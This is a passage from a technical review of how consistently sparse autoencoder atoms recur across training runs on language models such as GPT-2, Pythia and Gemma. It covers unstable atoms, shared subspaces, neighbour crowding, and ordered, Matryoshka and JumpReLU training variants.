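Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 atoms and k = 64 on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each atom, they estimated the probability that another run contains a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This probability averaged about 75%. Roughly half the atoms recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. With more training, the share of these unstable atoms levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens.

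The unstable atoms are active less often, and removing them barely lowered the explained variance, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones to compensate for their lower frequency. On a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, although automated explanations of the atoms could still score well.

The unstable atoms of different runs still together cover much the same directions. Their *effective rank*, a measure of how many directions a set of vectors fills, is about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with 80% for stable atoms. The leading directions from one run also approximate the unstable atoms of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs often choose different bases for a shared subspace. This subspace is still large, and part of the difference in rank is because there are only about a fifth as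 many unstable atoms as stable ones.

The result resembles Garfinkle and Hillar's proof, which finds subspaces first and then atoms. If the second step fails, the data can determine a subspace without determining its atoms. But the analogy is loose, because the proof compares one k-dimensional subspace per support, while Gerasimov and colleagues measured the span of all unstable atoms together.

They also built a synthetic example with 100 true atoms in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lie in one plane. Each sample is the sum of eight random atoms. Atoms outside the plane recurred in nearly every run, but those associated with the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. This dictionary violates the conditions of the stability theorem because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

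The data contain information about the individual atoms in the plane, because about a third of the samples use exactly one of them. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered these atoms by clustering samples with one active unstable atom. A different choice of basis cannot be the whole explanation. If twenty atoms were spread around a plane, at least one would almost always be within 46 degrees of any given direction in it, so the learned atoms must point out of the plane or be bunched together within it. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that basis choice may not explain every unstable atom in real models.

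### Which atoms recur

Atoms that are active more often recur more reliably when an autoencoder is retrained. For TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 between matched atoms that are active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most frequent ones. Automated explanations of pairs with a cosine above 0.58 scored 8.3 out of 10 for similarity, compared with 1.7 for the worst-matched pairs.

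In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that partial disagreement between autoencoders can be compatible with a true dictionary. They assume that every activation is an exact sparse combination of true atoms, and argue that a dictionary too small to hold them all still recovers the most prevalent ones if k is appropriate. As the theory predicts, about 70% of the atoms in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary up to 131,000. Between autoencoders trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of atoms matched. These tests used text-embedding models, and assuming exact sparsity ignores the noise and tails in real activations.

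However, frequency is not the best predictor of recurrence. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M three times at each of three sparsity levels. The share of atoms that recurred in both other runs was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256, where only 21% of the atoms were active often enough to evaluate.

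Lim and colleagues found that atoms in crowded regions recurred more than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region leaves more freedom to rotate. Worst-case theory also treats close atoms as harder to tell apart. At k = 64, ranking atoms by their average cosine with their ten nearest neighbours placed a stable atom above an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for frequency. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts to which every run assigns atoms.

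Stable atoms and their best matches in the other run were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had a median correlation of at most 0.03. The recurrence of stable atoms is therefore more than a coincidence of direction within a shared subspace, even though a crowded atom might pass the test just because the other run has some atom nearby.

### Training for consistency

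An ordinary reconstruction loss does not depend on the order of the atoms. Matryoshka autoencoders partly determine the order by also reconstructing the data from a few nested groups of atoms, so the early atoms have to be useful without the later ones. The *ordered autoencoder* of Wang and colleagues extends this to the first k atoms, for every k, so each atom has its own place in the order.

A global minimum of this loss does not always recover the true atoms in order of frequency, even when the data are exactly sparse and the dictionary meets the spark condition. The paper claims that every global minimum does so under these conditions, but there is a counterexample with k = 1, two equally common atoms 50 degrees apart with coefficient 1, and equal weight on reconstructions from one atom and from two. The true dictionary leaves half the samples unexplained when only the first atom is available,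 so its average loss is 0.25. Placing the first atom halfway between the true ones lowers the loss to 0.18.

In a synthetic test with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, the method still raised the average cosine between runs from 0.57 to 0.66 and the cosine with the true atoms from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma-2 2B, the order of the atoms was more consistent and the early atoms were more stable than with randomly chosen Matryoshka groups. Across the whole dictionary, however, stability was lower than for both Matryoshka variants, reconstruction was slightly worse, and training took more compute. Runs on different datasets agreed much more when they started from the same seed, probably because the later atoms barely moved from their initial values.

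Changing the activation rule can also make autoencoders more stable. In the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each atom, explained 90.2% of the variance with 3.8% unstable atoms. A TopK autoencoder with the same explained variance had 11.8% unstable atoms. JumpReLU used 93 active atoms on average, compared with 80 for TopK. A ReLU autoencoder with an ℓ1 penalty had fewer than 1% unstable atoms but explained at most 85.6% of the variance.

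Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from several runs. They pooled the atoms, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to recur, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder and had few unstable atoms, but building it required several full training runs. The brief training at the end also moved some atoms towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.
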